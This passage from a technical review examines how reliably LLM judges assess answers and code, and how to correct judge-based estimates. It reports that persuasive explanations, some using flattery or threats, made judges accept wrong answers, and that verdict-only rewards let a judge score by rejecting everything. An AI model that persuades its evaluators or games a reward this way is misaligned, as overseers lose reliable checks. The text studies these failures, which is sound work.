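| OLMo2-7B | 56% | 48% | 84% | 0.65 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 63% | 32% | 84% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 | 71% | 43% | 57% | 0.64 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77% | 17% | 35% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 5% | 28% | 0.56 |

When a reader had correctly rejected one of DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers, it accepted the answer 72 per cent of the time after seeing the justification. With OLMo2-7B, the rate was only 16 per cent.

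The comparison overstates the text's effect on readers. They could reason briefly before the first judgment but not before the second, so some may have changed their verdict because they could not work out the answer beforehand. DeepSeek-V3 also made only about 33 mistakes on the 200 questions, probably on harder questions than those OLMo2-7B mostly got wrong. Still, the result fits Ahtisham and colleagues' suspicion that errors become harder to spot as models become more fluent.

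Changing only the style of the justifications did little. Numbered steps, formal language and shorter text had inconsistent effects, and all three made matters worse on school word problems. Hedging only the answers the model was least sure about worked no better than hedging all of them, and neither helped much.

Adding new information helped. On mathematics, a model compared the answer with alternative solutions and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed, which raised balanced verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08. This method did not help consistently on factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewriting model added a note beside any judged false or unverifiable, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. These gains are small given that the text now contains explicit warnings.

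### Planted errors in moral reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 participants a picture and a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning for it. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted one error in the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated their agreement with the verdict from 1 to 7.

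The table below shows the share who reported an error. A verdict counts as right if it matches the situation's label in the source dataset.

| Reasoning | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Participants were much more likely to report errors in reasoning that led to a wrong verdict, even when the researchers had planted none. But their reports on reasoning without planted errors were only a weak signal of wrong verdicts, with an AUROC of about 0.62.

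But the participants probably didn't get this from the reasoning. When the reasoning was intact, their average agreement was 5.9 with right verdicts and 2.5 with wrong ones. They evidently had their own view of whether the behaviour was acceptable, and many seem to have used the verdict to assess the reasoning rather than the reverse. That only works for a reader who already has a good idea of the answer, unlike someone who asks a judge to assess a proof they can't follow.

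Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. Across both kinds of verdict, participants reported an error in 39 per cent of the reasoning with a missing step, compared with 69 per cent for contradictions and 66 per cent for invented details. Some may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Six models that looked for the same errors also did worst on missing steps. In a further test, a general prompt caught 31 per cent of missing steps and a prompt that described the types of error caught 79 per cent, each with false alarms on 20 per cent of the intact reasoning. A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps caught 90 per cent but raised false alarms on half of the intact reasoning.

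Participants were less likely to report an error when the reasoning sounded confident. 41 per cent reported one when it was full of words like "clearly" and "definitely", compared with 50 per cent when it was full of words like "might" and "perhaps". These figures seem to include responses to the intact reasoning, so part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms. Tone had no significant effect on how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the model. Hedged wording may therefore prompt readers to check the reasoning more closely without making them doubt the conclusion.

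### When the judged answer comes with an argument

Two other experiments show how model judges react when the answer they are assessing argues persuasively for a wrong conclusion. They don't directly test whether a judge's own rationale reveals its errors, but they matter to anyone who plans to have a second model review the first one's reasons.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The images included medical scans and charts, and 96 of the 180 answers were wrong. The judges saw each answer first without an explanation and then with various explanations written by GPT-5.4 mini. Some were plain justifications, some were the reasoning the model had produced along with the answer, and others used 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery and threats.

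Judges rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers, but only 29.7 per cent when the answers came with a plain justification. The persuasion techniques misled judges no more than a plain justification did. The researchers also had models rate how much rhetoric each technique's explanations contained, and the ratings did not correlate with how much the technique misled the judges. When an explanation was added to wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", the judge accepted them 36 to 39 per cent of the time.

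Judges also rejected fewer right answers, however. A plain justification lowered that rate from 23.3 to 12.6 per cent. The judges might have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they might simply have become more willing to accept any answer. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate these two effects. If W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and C is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

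discriminability: d′ = z(W) − z(C)

criterion: c = ½ × (z(W) + z(C))

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A higher d′ means that the judge separates right and wrong answers better. A lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. The last two columns below apply these formulas to the averages over the 14 judges:

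| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Reasoning produced with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Generic text with no specific content | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Reasoning taken from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

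A plausible explanation made the judges' criterion more lenient, and an irrelevant one made it much stricter, but neither clearly changed their discriminability, which is how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so anyone tracking only accuracy would have missed most of the change.

A judge that is too lenient is easier to correct than one that can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, because the user can demand stronger evidence before accepting an answer. When ten of the judges were told to be conservative, the share of wrong answers they rejected rose on average by about a quarter of its original value. The change ranged from a gain of 23 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B to a loss of 1 point for InternVL3.5 8B, so the instruction needs testing on each judge.

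The averages don't rule out real changes in discriminability. For plain justifications, the 95 per cent interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide when the starting value is only about 0.5. Two judges also went against the trend. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter with explanations, and GPT-5.6 Luna became better at both rejecting wrong answers and accepting right ones. The judges also ran at the lowest reasoning level available, and judges that work through the question first may be harder to mislead.

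### Strong judges and long reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found an apparent exception in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They showed LLM judges answers to factual questions with and without the long reasoning traces that led to them. Weak judges accepted many more answers when they saw the reasoning, while strong judges often accepted fewer and agreed with the reference answers more often. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence to some extent.

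Most of the answers were wrong, though. On one set of 500 questions, Qwen3-8B answered only 116 correctly, so a judge could improve its accuracy just by rejecting more. Calculating the rates separately for wrong and right answers gives a different picture:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, without reasoning | With reasoning | Right answers rejected, without reasoning | With reasoning | Balanced accuracy, without reasoning | With reasoning |
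|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 16% | 4% | 67% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 11% | 17% | 79% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 9% | 25% | 73% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% | 81% | 74% |

With the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall accuracy rose from 76 to 84 per cent, but its balanced accuracy fell from 81 to 74 per cent. It rejected 81 more wrong answers, but also 40 more right ones. DeepSeek-V3.1's balanced accuracy rose a little, but its discrimination (d′) was about the same either way. These strong judges mostly became stricter, while Qwen3-8B, the weak judge, mostly became more lenient. Qwen3-8B also lost some discrimination, as its d′ fell from about 1.0 to 0.65.

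Better writing swayed even the strict judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning.

Another test suggests that the judges were responding partly to how well the text flowed. The researchers used questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly 45 per cent of the time. When they added four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to the start of its reasoning, the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 49 to 18 per cent. GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59 per cent of the right answers, although neither the answers nor the original reasoning had changed. Putting the same statements at the end lowered the share only to 39 per cent.

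### Why trained detectors can find errors that readers miss

These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that a rationale's wording can predict a wrong verdict. Using only the stated reasons, Ahtisham and colleagues' classifier correctly sorted 81 per cent of classroom labels into right and wrong. But in *PRIMEAPE*, the rationales fitted their verdicts equally well whether the verdicts were right or wrong.

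The difference is partly due to the task. The classroom labels have written definitions, so a reader can sometimes tell from the judge's reason that it misapplied one, as with some of the wrong "restating" labels. The survey-tool rationale is wrong only because one annotator preferred the more detailed response, which a reader can't tell from the rationale itself. Errors in arithmetic or code should be closer to the classroom case, provided the reader can check the work.

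The studies also addressed different questions. A text can express its verdict perfectly and still contain signs of error, such as unusual length. In *PRIMEAPE*, rationales for wrong verdicts were slightly longer than those for correct ones (35 words versus 31 in joint calls). Nobody has reported training a classifier on these rationales, so they may contain more information about errors than the readers' results suggest.

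A trained detector can also learn how often the judge has been wrong before, which a person can't tell from a single rationale, however sensible it seems. Annotators named a winner in only 5.4 per cent of the safety comparisons. If a judge names a winner in 40 per cent of them, at least 86 per cent of those verdicts must be wrong. A detector trained on labelled verdicts would quickly learn to distrust any safety verdict other than a tie, and it would need the rationale only to identify the verdict.

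For the same reason, a detector's success doesn't prove that the reasoning itself contains signs of error. Both detector studies lacked a verdict-only baseline, so some of the detectors' advantage over human readers may come from the judge's error rate for each kind of verdict, which a person could look up in a table. A fairer comparison would give people and a trained detector the same rationales, tell the people those error rates, and ask both whether each verdict is right.

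## A worked case: judging whether code meets its specification

Code is a good subject for comparing verdicts with reasoning, because running a program can show whether either is right. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) collected LLMs' verdicts and rationales for the same programs. They also ran the corrections the LLMs proposed to see whether these could expose wrong verdicts.

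The study used more than 700 short Python tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one, which made over 1,400 programs in all. GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 acted as judges. They read the requirement and the code, without running anything, and decided whether the program met the requirement. These are older models, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current judges perform.

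Each of the three prompts required a yes-or-no verdict. The first required nothing else, the second also required a short explanation, and the third required an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was no. The verdict always came first, so any difference in their results comes from the request for an explanation, as in Chiang and Lee's experiment with summaries.

### How the request for an explanation changed the verdicts

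On the 164 HumanEval tasks, the first two prompts gave these results:

| Judge | Buggy code accepted, verdict only | With explanation | Correct code rejected, verdict only | With explanation | Balanced accuracy, verdict only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 0% | 26.2% | 58.5% | 86% | 71% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.4% | 1.2% | 26.2% | 34.1% | 86% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 7.3% | 25.6% | 23.2% | 83% | 85% |
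| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 6.7% | 57.3% | 86.6% | 63% | 53% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% | 14.6% | 35.9% | 31.1% | 79% | 77% |

When asked to explain its verdicts, GPT-4o caught the four buggy programs it had previously accepted, but it also rejected 96 correct programs, up from 43. Asking for a corrected program as well raised the number of correct programs rejected to 120. Claude and Llama also became stricter, while Gemini hardly changed and Mistral became more lenient.

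As with the judges that Cai and colleagues tested, these shifts could come from a change in the threshold for rejecting code or in the ability to tell correct code from buggy code. Balanced accuracy helps distinguish the two. For GPT-4o it fell by 15 points, because accuracy dropped far more on correct code than it rose on buggy code. For Gemini it rose by 2 points, and both kinds of error became rarer, which can't result from a change in threshold alone. But Gemini's gain amounts to six programs out of 328, so it may be due to chance.

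Balanced accuracy can also fall because the threshold for accepting a program is too strict, even if discrimination hasn't worsened. GPT-4o's d′, which measures only discrimination, was about 2.6 with the verdict alone and about 2.5 with an explanation. The second figure counts its zero false acceptances as half of one, because d′ would otherwise be infinite. With an explanation, GPT-4o could apparently still tell correct programs from incorrect ones about as well, but it had become much too strict.

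A reviewer that starts rejecting a bad patch has not necessarily become better at telling bad patches from good ones. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a small Llama reviewer accepted a bad patch to Django, a Python web framework, in all five votes. When it also received a list of warnings about the patch, it rejected the patch all five times. But with warnings of this kind, it also rejected 75.5 per cent of acceptable patches.

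The same problem affects a remedy that Jin and Chen tried in an earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025). One of its prompts told the judge to describe what the program should do, then what it actually does, and only then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85 per cent of correct HumanEval code, up from 52 per cent. But the study contained no buggy code, so a judge that had merely become more lenient would have produced the same result.

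### The reasons for rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 rationales for false rejections by the main reason each one gave:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The program's logic is wrong or a step is missing | 48.2% |
| The program violates a requirement that the task doesn't contain | 14.1% |
| The program handles a boundary wrongly, for example with < instead of ≤ | 13.2% |
| The program violates a requirement that the judge has misread | 11.7% |
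| All other reasons | 12.8% |

Few of these rationales complained about style or speed, so most looked like ordinary bug reports, and a reader couldn't dismiss them as fussy. But many of the claims about faulty logic didn't give a specific input on which the program fails, as a good bug report would.

### When the rationale contradicts the verdict

Jin and Chen had GPT-4o, which was also one of the judges, check whether each rationale supported its verdict. It found 61 contradictions in its own judgments. In 93 per cent of them, it had rejected the code but written a rationale that described the code as correct. Gemini had 147 contradictions, and in 88 per cent of them it had accepted the code but described a fault in it. Most of Llama's and Mistral's contradictions were also of this kind, while Claude's were more evenly split between the two.

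These percentages are shares of the contradictions, not of all verdicts. For GPT-4o, 57 of the 61 contradictions (93 per cent) were rejections. It made about 1,090 false rejections under the two prompts that asked for explanations, so even if all 57 were wrong, a check for contradictions would have caught only about 5 per cent of them. This is similar to *PRIMEAPE*, where the rationales for wrong verdicts nearly always fitted those verdicts.

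Gemini's contradictions might be more informative. Under these two prompts, it accepted buggy code about 135 times, and about 129 of its acceptances came with a rationale that described a fault. Those rationales would expose nearly all of its false acceptances if the 129 were mostly of buggy code, but almost none if Gemini was mostly describing imaginary faults in correct code. Jin and Chen don't report how many of the 129 were of buggy code, so there is no way to tell.

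Asking for a corrected program made some judges' rationales less consistent and others' more consistent. The number of contradictory or unclear rationales rose from 24 to 39 for GPT-4o and fell from 185 to 128 for Gemini.

### Naming the symptom and naming the bug

A judge can reach the right verdict on code for the wrong reason, as it can on the proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. When a judge correctly rejected a buggy program, GPT-4o compared the judge's rationale with the known defect. Depending on the judge and the benchmark, 91 to 100 per cent of rationales named the right symptom, such as wrong output or a crash, but only 38 to 75 per cent named the right type of bug, out of six types that include missing logic and a wrong value.

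Naming the symptom is probably too easy to be strong evidence of valid judgment. Many bugs produce wrong output, and a rationale for rejecting a program will usually mention that. The figures for the type of bug may understate performance, as Jin and Chen's example suggests. A function counts the digits of a number by removing them one at a time. The loop should stop when the number reaches 0, but the buggy version stops at 12. Given 12345, it goes to 1234, 123 and 12, and reports three digits instead of five.

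The judge's rationale identified the faulty stopping condition and explained that the loop should continue to 0. But it called the problem missing logic, while the dataset classes it as a wrong value, so Jin and Chen count the rationale as right about the symptom and wrong about the cause. A programmer could still use this rationale to fix the bug, whichever category the bug belongs to.

The rationale's account of the symptom is the weaker part. It predicted incorrect results for three test numbers, including 11223305 and 4123459, but for these two the loop would never end. Neither number becomes 12 as it loses digits, and both shrink to 0 and stay there.

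### Running the judge's suggested fix

Jin and Chen then built a filter for the judges' rejections. When a judge rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, the filter runs both on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. What happens next depends on the results:

| Original program | Suggested fix | Likely explanation | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
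| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The fix was unnecessary | Accept |
| Passes | Fails | The fix would break working code | Accept |
| Fails | Passes | The fix repairs a real bug | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | The extra tests or the fix may be wrong | Use only the benchmark tests and ask the judge again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, keep the rejection |

Newer models also break working code when they try to improve it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had one model write solutions to 116 programming problems and another review and correct them without running any code. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude Opus 4.7's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13, and the share that passed the tests fell from 91 to 83 per cent. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, it fixed 26 and broke 5.

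On HumanEval, the filter lowered the average false rejection rate across the five judges from 54.8 to 16.3 per cent. False acceptances rose only from 3.7 to 4.6 per cent, so the filter did more than loosen the threshold. Average balanced accuracy rose from 71 to 90 per cent. False rejections also fell from 69 to 29 per cent on MBPP and from 51 to 24 per cent on QuixBugs.

The filter can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can't reduce false acceptances. Yet Gemini's false acceptance rate fell from 7.8 to 6.4 per cent on HumanEval, so something besides the filter must have affected some of these figures. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the main result.

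The benchmark tests are a bigger problem. The correct programs are the benchmarks' own reference solutions, so they should pass the benchmarks' tests. Anyone with those tests could have run them on every program and avoided nearly all of the false rejections without a judge. The filter still left 16 per cent on HumanEval, possibly because some of the extra tests checked for things that weren't in the requirement.

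The suggested fix also has less influence than the design implies. If the original program passes, the filter accepts it whether the fix works or not. The fix matters mainly when the original fails, because a fix that passes the same tests is evidence that the tests are reasonable. The judge's output became more useful once it included something executable, but most of the improvement came from running the original program. A better experiment would give the filter only the tests that GPT-4o wrote, since new code often has no others.

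### Asking for a counterexample instead

A judge can also support a rejection with a counterexample, meaning an input on which the program fails. This is direct evidence about the program under review, which many of the false bug reports lacked. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with more recent models on 900 programs for problems from the 2026 USACO programming contests. Five language models and five people wrote the programs, a third of which were correct. Each judge gave a verdict, a diagnosis and, for most kinds of failure, a short script that prints a counterexample. The judges could not see the official tests or a reference solution. The researchers then checked whether the input was allowed and whether the program failed on it.

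On the hard problems, GPT-5.5 without tools rejected about 20 per cent of the correct programs and accepted about 4 per cent of the faulty ones. It was still too strict, though much less so than the older judges. On the easy problems, it rejected about 3 per cent of the correct programs and accepted about 7 per cent of the faulty ones, so it was no longer too strict.

Working counterexamples separated GPT-5.5's right rejections from its wrong ones very well. It found one for 92 per cent of the faulty programs on the hard problems, and correct programs have none. By a rough calculation from the published rates, about 9 per cent of all its rejections were wrong, compared with about 70 per cent of those without a working counterexample.

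This calculation requires a reference solution to provide the right output. Someone reviewing new code usually doesn't have one, but may be able to work out the right output for a small input. Most of the valid inputs from Arbiter, a model that Deng and colleagues trained for this task, were under a kilobyte.

A counterexample can reveal an error in the reference standard. One program in the study, written to construct a list of numbers within given minimums and maximums, had passed all the official tests. It used zero to mean "no minimum given", but zero was also an allowed minimum. Arbiter detected this conflict and produced a test case that called for a list of length one with a minimum of zero, for which the program wrongly reported no solution.

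As with mathematical proofs, an acceptance is harder to check than a rejection, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that a program is correct.

Deng and colleagues also found that rewarding only the verdict gave Arbiter little incentive to look for evidence. About 85 per cent of the training programs were faulty, so a judge could score well by rejecting every program. Under this reward, the average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one, and accuracy on new programs stayed between 56 and 58 per cent. In the final version, correctly rejecting a faulty program earned a reward of 0.05, and finding a valid input that made it fail earned another 0.75.

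Three competitive programmers read 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses. Among programs that compiled, its counterexamples worked for 72 per cent of the correct diagnoses and 10 per cent of the incorrect or empty ones. Of the 163 diagnoses that correctly identified a bug, 82 per cent pointed to the responsible code, and only 7 per cent described only the symptom. This is a more useful measure than whether bug categories match, although it covers only one specially trained judge.

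A counterexample script is better evidence that a program has a bug, but a written diagnosis seems to help more in fixing it. When another model tried to repair the rejected programs, the verdict with a diagnosis led to higher scores than the verdict with a counterexample script in 10 of 12 comparisons.

### Plausible patches and the newest reviewers

In another late-2026 study, the pattern of errors was the reverse of the one that Jin and Chen found. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django that coding agents had written. The reviewers could read the whole codebase and run their own tests. All the patches had passed the usual benchmark tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard, based mainly on stronger tests. The reviewers worked at three effort settings, and these are some of the results:

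| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | 64% |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | 74% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | 71% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | 58% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% | 58% |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | 69% |

Raising Haiku's effort from low to medium seems to have shifted its threshold for rejecting patches. It caught 8 more wrong patches but also rejected 5 more correct ones, which left its balanced accuracy the same. Raising Opus's effort from low to high seems to have made it better at telling wrong patches from correct ones, since it caught 12 more wrong patches and rejected no more correct ones.

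Whether a judge mostly rejects good code or mostly accepts bad code depends on the code and the instructions as well as the model, so the reversal doesn't show that newer models are generally too lenient. Shen and colleagues chose incorrect patches that had already passed one set of tests, so the obvious bugs were gone. Their prompt also told the reviewers to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

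The reviews often contained information that the verdicts lacked. Across all models and settings, reviewers rejected wrong patches 205 times, and 146 of those reviews named the defect that made the patch wrong. Reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and 111 of those reviews also named the defect.

The study doesn't show whether rejecting every patch whose review mentions a defect would work. Shen and colleagues analysed the comments in accepting reviews only when the patch was wrong. If reviewers mention similar concerns when they accept correct patches, this rule would also reject good code. Language models did the analysis, and no person validated it.

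In many of these cases, the reviewer may have been right to accept the patch after describing the behaviour that the failing test checks, because the original bug report may not have required that behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three models under test, judged that the report didn't require it for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, and found a clear requirement for only 6.

Running the code can't settle that kind of disagreement. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a reproduction, such as a specific input and the output it produced. But 27 of the 232 rejected a patch that was correct by the study's standard, and 18 of those 27 described a real defect that Django's official fix also has.

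## Combining verdict and reasoning to decide what to accept, reject or review

A team can estimate what share of its system's answers are sound from the judge's verdicts and some human labels, without reading the judge's reasoning. If the team has to act on each answer, it also needs to know which verdicts to doubt, and the reasoning may help with that.

### Estimating the pass rate

The share of work that a judge passes is a biased estimate of the share that is sound. Let θ be the true share of sound work and p the share the judge passes. The judge passes sound work at its rate of correct acceptance (TPR) and flawed work at 1 minus its rate of correct rejection (TNR), so

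p = TPR × θ + (1 − TNR) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

The invented judge of 1,000 works had a TPR of 80 per cent and a TNR of 70 per cent, and it passed 55 per cent of the works. The formula gives (0.55 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.5, or 50 per cent, which is the true share of sound works. When 900 of the works were sound, the judge passed 75 per cent, and the formula gives 90 per cent, which is again the true share. The raw pass rate was 5 points too high in the first case and 15 points too low in the second.

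Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The correction matters most when the rate is low. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a TPR of 87.1 per cent and a TNR of 96.8 per cent. With these values, the formula lowers a raw rate of 5 per cent to about 2 per cent, because most of the apparent matches are false alarms, but leaves a raw rate of 20 per cent at 20 per cent.

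The two rates come from a labelled sample, and errors in them carry over into the corrected rate. If people label 200 works for the invented judge, and half of those works are sound, the 95 per cent interval around its corrected rate of 50 per cent extends about 13 points either way. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide in total, but the corrected rate there is zero, so the lower half of the interval is cut off.

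If people instead labelled 200 works at random and ignored the judge, the interval would be only about 7 points either way. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that a judge with equal TPR and TNR needs both to exceed about 85 per cent for the correction to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited judged work. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

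PPI++ uses the labels more efficiently. It starts from the share of sound work in the labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the work and its pass rate on the sample. The fraction shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor. In the example, PPI++ would narrow the interval to about 6 points either way. But it needs a labelled sample that is representative of the work, while the correction formula only needs the judge's error rates to be the same in the sample as in the rest of the work. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested samples with the wrong share of positive labels. The formula's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while a method that relied on the share being correct was off by up to 14 points.

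The formula's denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes sound and flawed work equally often. In one test on code in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, J was 0.05, and dividing by it would multiply any error in the numerator by 20.

When a judge reports no faults, the work may be good or the judge may be unable to detect the faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of transaction agents in production, points out that nobody can put an upper limit on the true fault rate in that case without human labels. If labels had shown that the judge catches one fault in five, and it reported none in 1,000 items, then at most about 1.5 per cent of the items would be faulty.

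### Comparing two systems

Comparing systems is riskier because the judge may make different errors on each system's work. Suppose half the work from each of systems A and B is sound, and the judge passes 80 per cent of the sound work from either. It rejects 70 per cent of A's flawed work but only 50 per cent of B's, perhaps because B writes more fluently. It passes 55 per cent of A's work overall and 65 per cent of B's. Correcting both figures with the error rates measured on A gives 50 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B, so B appears 20 points ahead when the two are tied. Using one set of error rates for both systems can never fix a comparison that ranks them in the wrong order, because it only divides the raw difference by J, the judge's pass rate on sound work minus its pass rate on flawed work.

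Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
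| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction gave a wrong result with high confidence, and the separate correction was too imprecise to use. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, both with intervals, and weakening the claim when either looks bad.

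### Deciding which verdicts to review

When single items matter, a simple rule compares costs. If e is the chance that a verdict is wrong, C is the cost of acting on a wrong verdict and r is the cost of a review that finds the right answer, then a review is worthwhile when

e × C > r, or equivalently e > r / C.

A text signal changes e, the chance that a verdict is wrong. In the running example, a quarter of the verdicts are wrong, so the odds of an error are 1 to 3. The signal flags 60 per cent of wrong verdicts and 20 per cent of right ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.2, or 3. The odds become even, and e rises to 50 per cent. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The odds become 1 to 6, and e falls to about 14 per cent.

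If a wrong verdict costs three times as much as a review, the threshold is 33 per cent, and only the flagged verdicts need review. If it costs ten times as much, the threshold is 10 per cent, and every verdict does. The table gives the total cost for the 1,000 works, counted in reviews:

| Policy | A wrong verdict costs 3 reviews | A wrong verdict costs 10 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every verdict | 750 | 2,500 |
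| Review only flagged verdicts | 600 | 1,300 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |

This signal affects the decision only when a wrong verdict costs between two and seven times as much as a review. If a wrong verdict costs less than that, no verdict is worth reviewing, and if it costs more, every verdict is.

The verdict itself also belongs in the calculation. Here is the chance that a verdict is wrong in both versions of the example, assuming that the signal works equally well on passes and fails:

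| Share of sound work | Flagged pass | Unflagged pass | Flagged fail | Unflagged fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 16% | 46% | 13% |
| 90% | 11% | 2% | 89% | 56% |

When most work is sound, a flagged pass is still much more likely to be correct than an unflagged fail. Reviewing only flagged verdicts would miss the unflagged fails, more than half of which are wrong.

False acceptances and false rejections usually cause different losses too. If s is the chance that the work is sound, accepting it has an expected loss of (1 − s) times the loss from a false acceptance, and rejecting it has an expected loss of s times the loss from a false rejection. The best choice among accepting, rejecting and reviewing is the one with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the loss from a false acceptance is ten times that of a review, and the loss from a false rejection is three times that of a review.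 With equal shares of sound and flawed work, it makes sense to review every pass, but only the flagged fails.

Doing this calculation outside the judge is safer than telling the judge the costs and letting it decide. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that stating the costs affected models' decisions only when the models used extended thinking.

### Using the verdict probability in the same way

A low verdict probability can also serve as a flag. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev, the decision model that returns probabilities without text, as a cheap first judge. They ran it on each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results. They accepted Jev's verdict when its probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise used GPT-6's.

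On 1,610 pairs not used to choose the threshold, this sent 31.5 per cent to GPT-6, including 85 per cent of those Jev had judged wrongly. The combination was right on 93.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 92.5 per cent for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41 per cent as much. These figures imply that a probability below 0.9 multiplied the odds of an error by about 3.3, and a higher one by about 0.2. In the running example, a flag raises the odds of an error by about as much, but the absence of a flag lowers them much less.

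Jev's probability was a weaker signal where a polished wrong answer misled the judge. Its AUROC was 0.87 when the better response was more elaborate and 0.76 when the worse response was more elaborate. On free-form answers with no reference text, the probability was no better than chance, so no threshold on it would have helped.

Multiplying the odds for a low probability by the odds for a text flag is correct only if the two signals are independent among right verdicts and among wrong ones. They often won't be, because a hard item can cause both. With enough labels, it is better to count how often the verdict is wrong for each combination of signals, or to fit one classifier to all the signals.

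Some review can be automated. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain LLM judge first searches the web for evidence and passes the item to a person only if it is still uncertain.

### What to use under which conditions

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge make specific claims that someone can check? | Check them, with a program if possible | Treat the text only as a statistical signal |
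| Is the verdict a fail? | Check the error it reports | Use the verdict probability, a different judge or a random audit |
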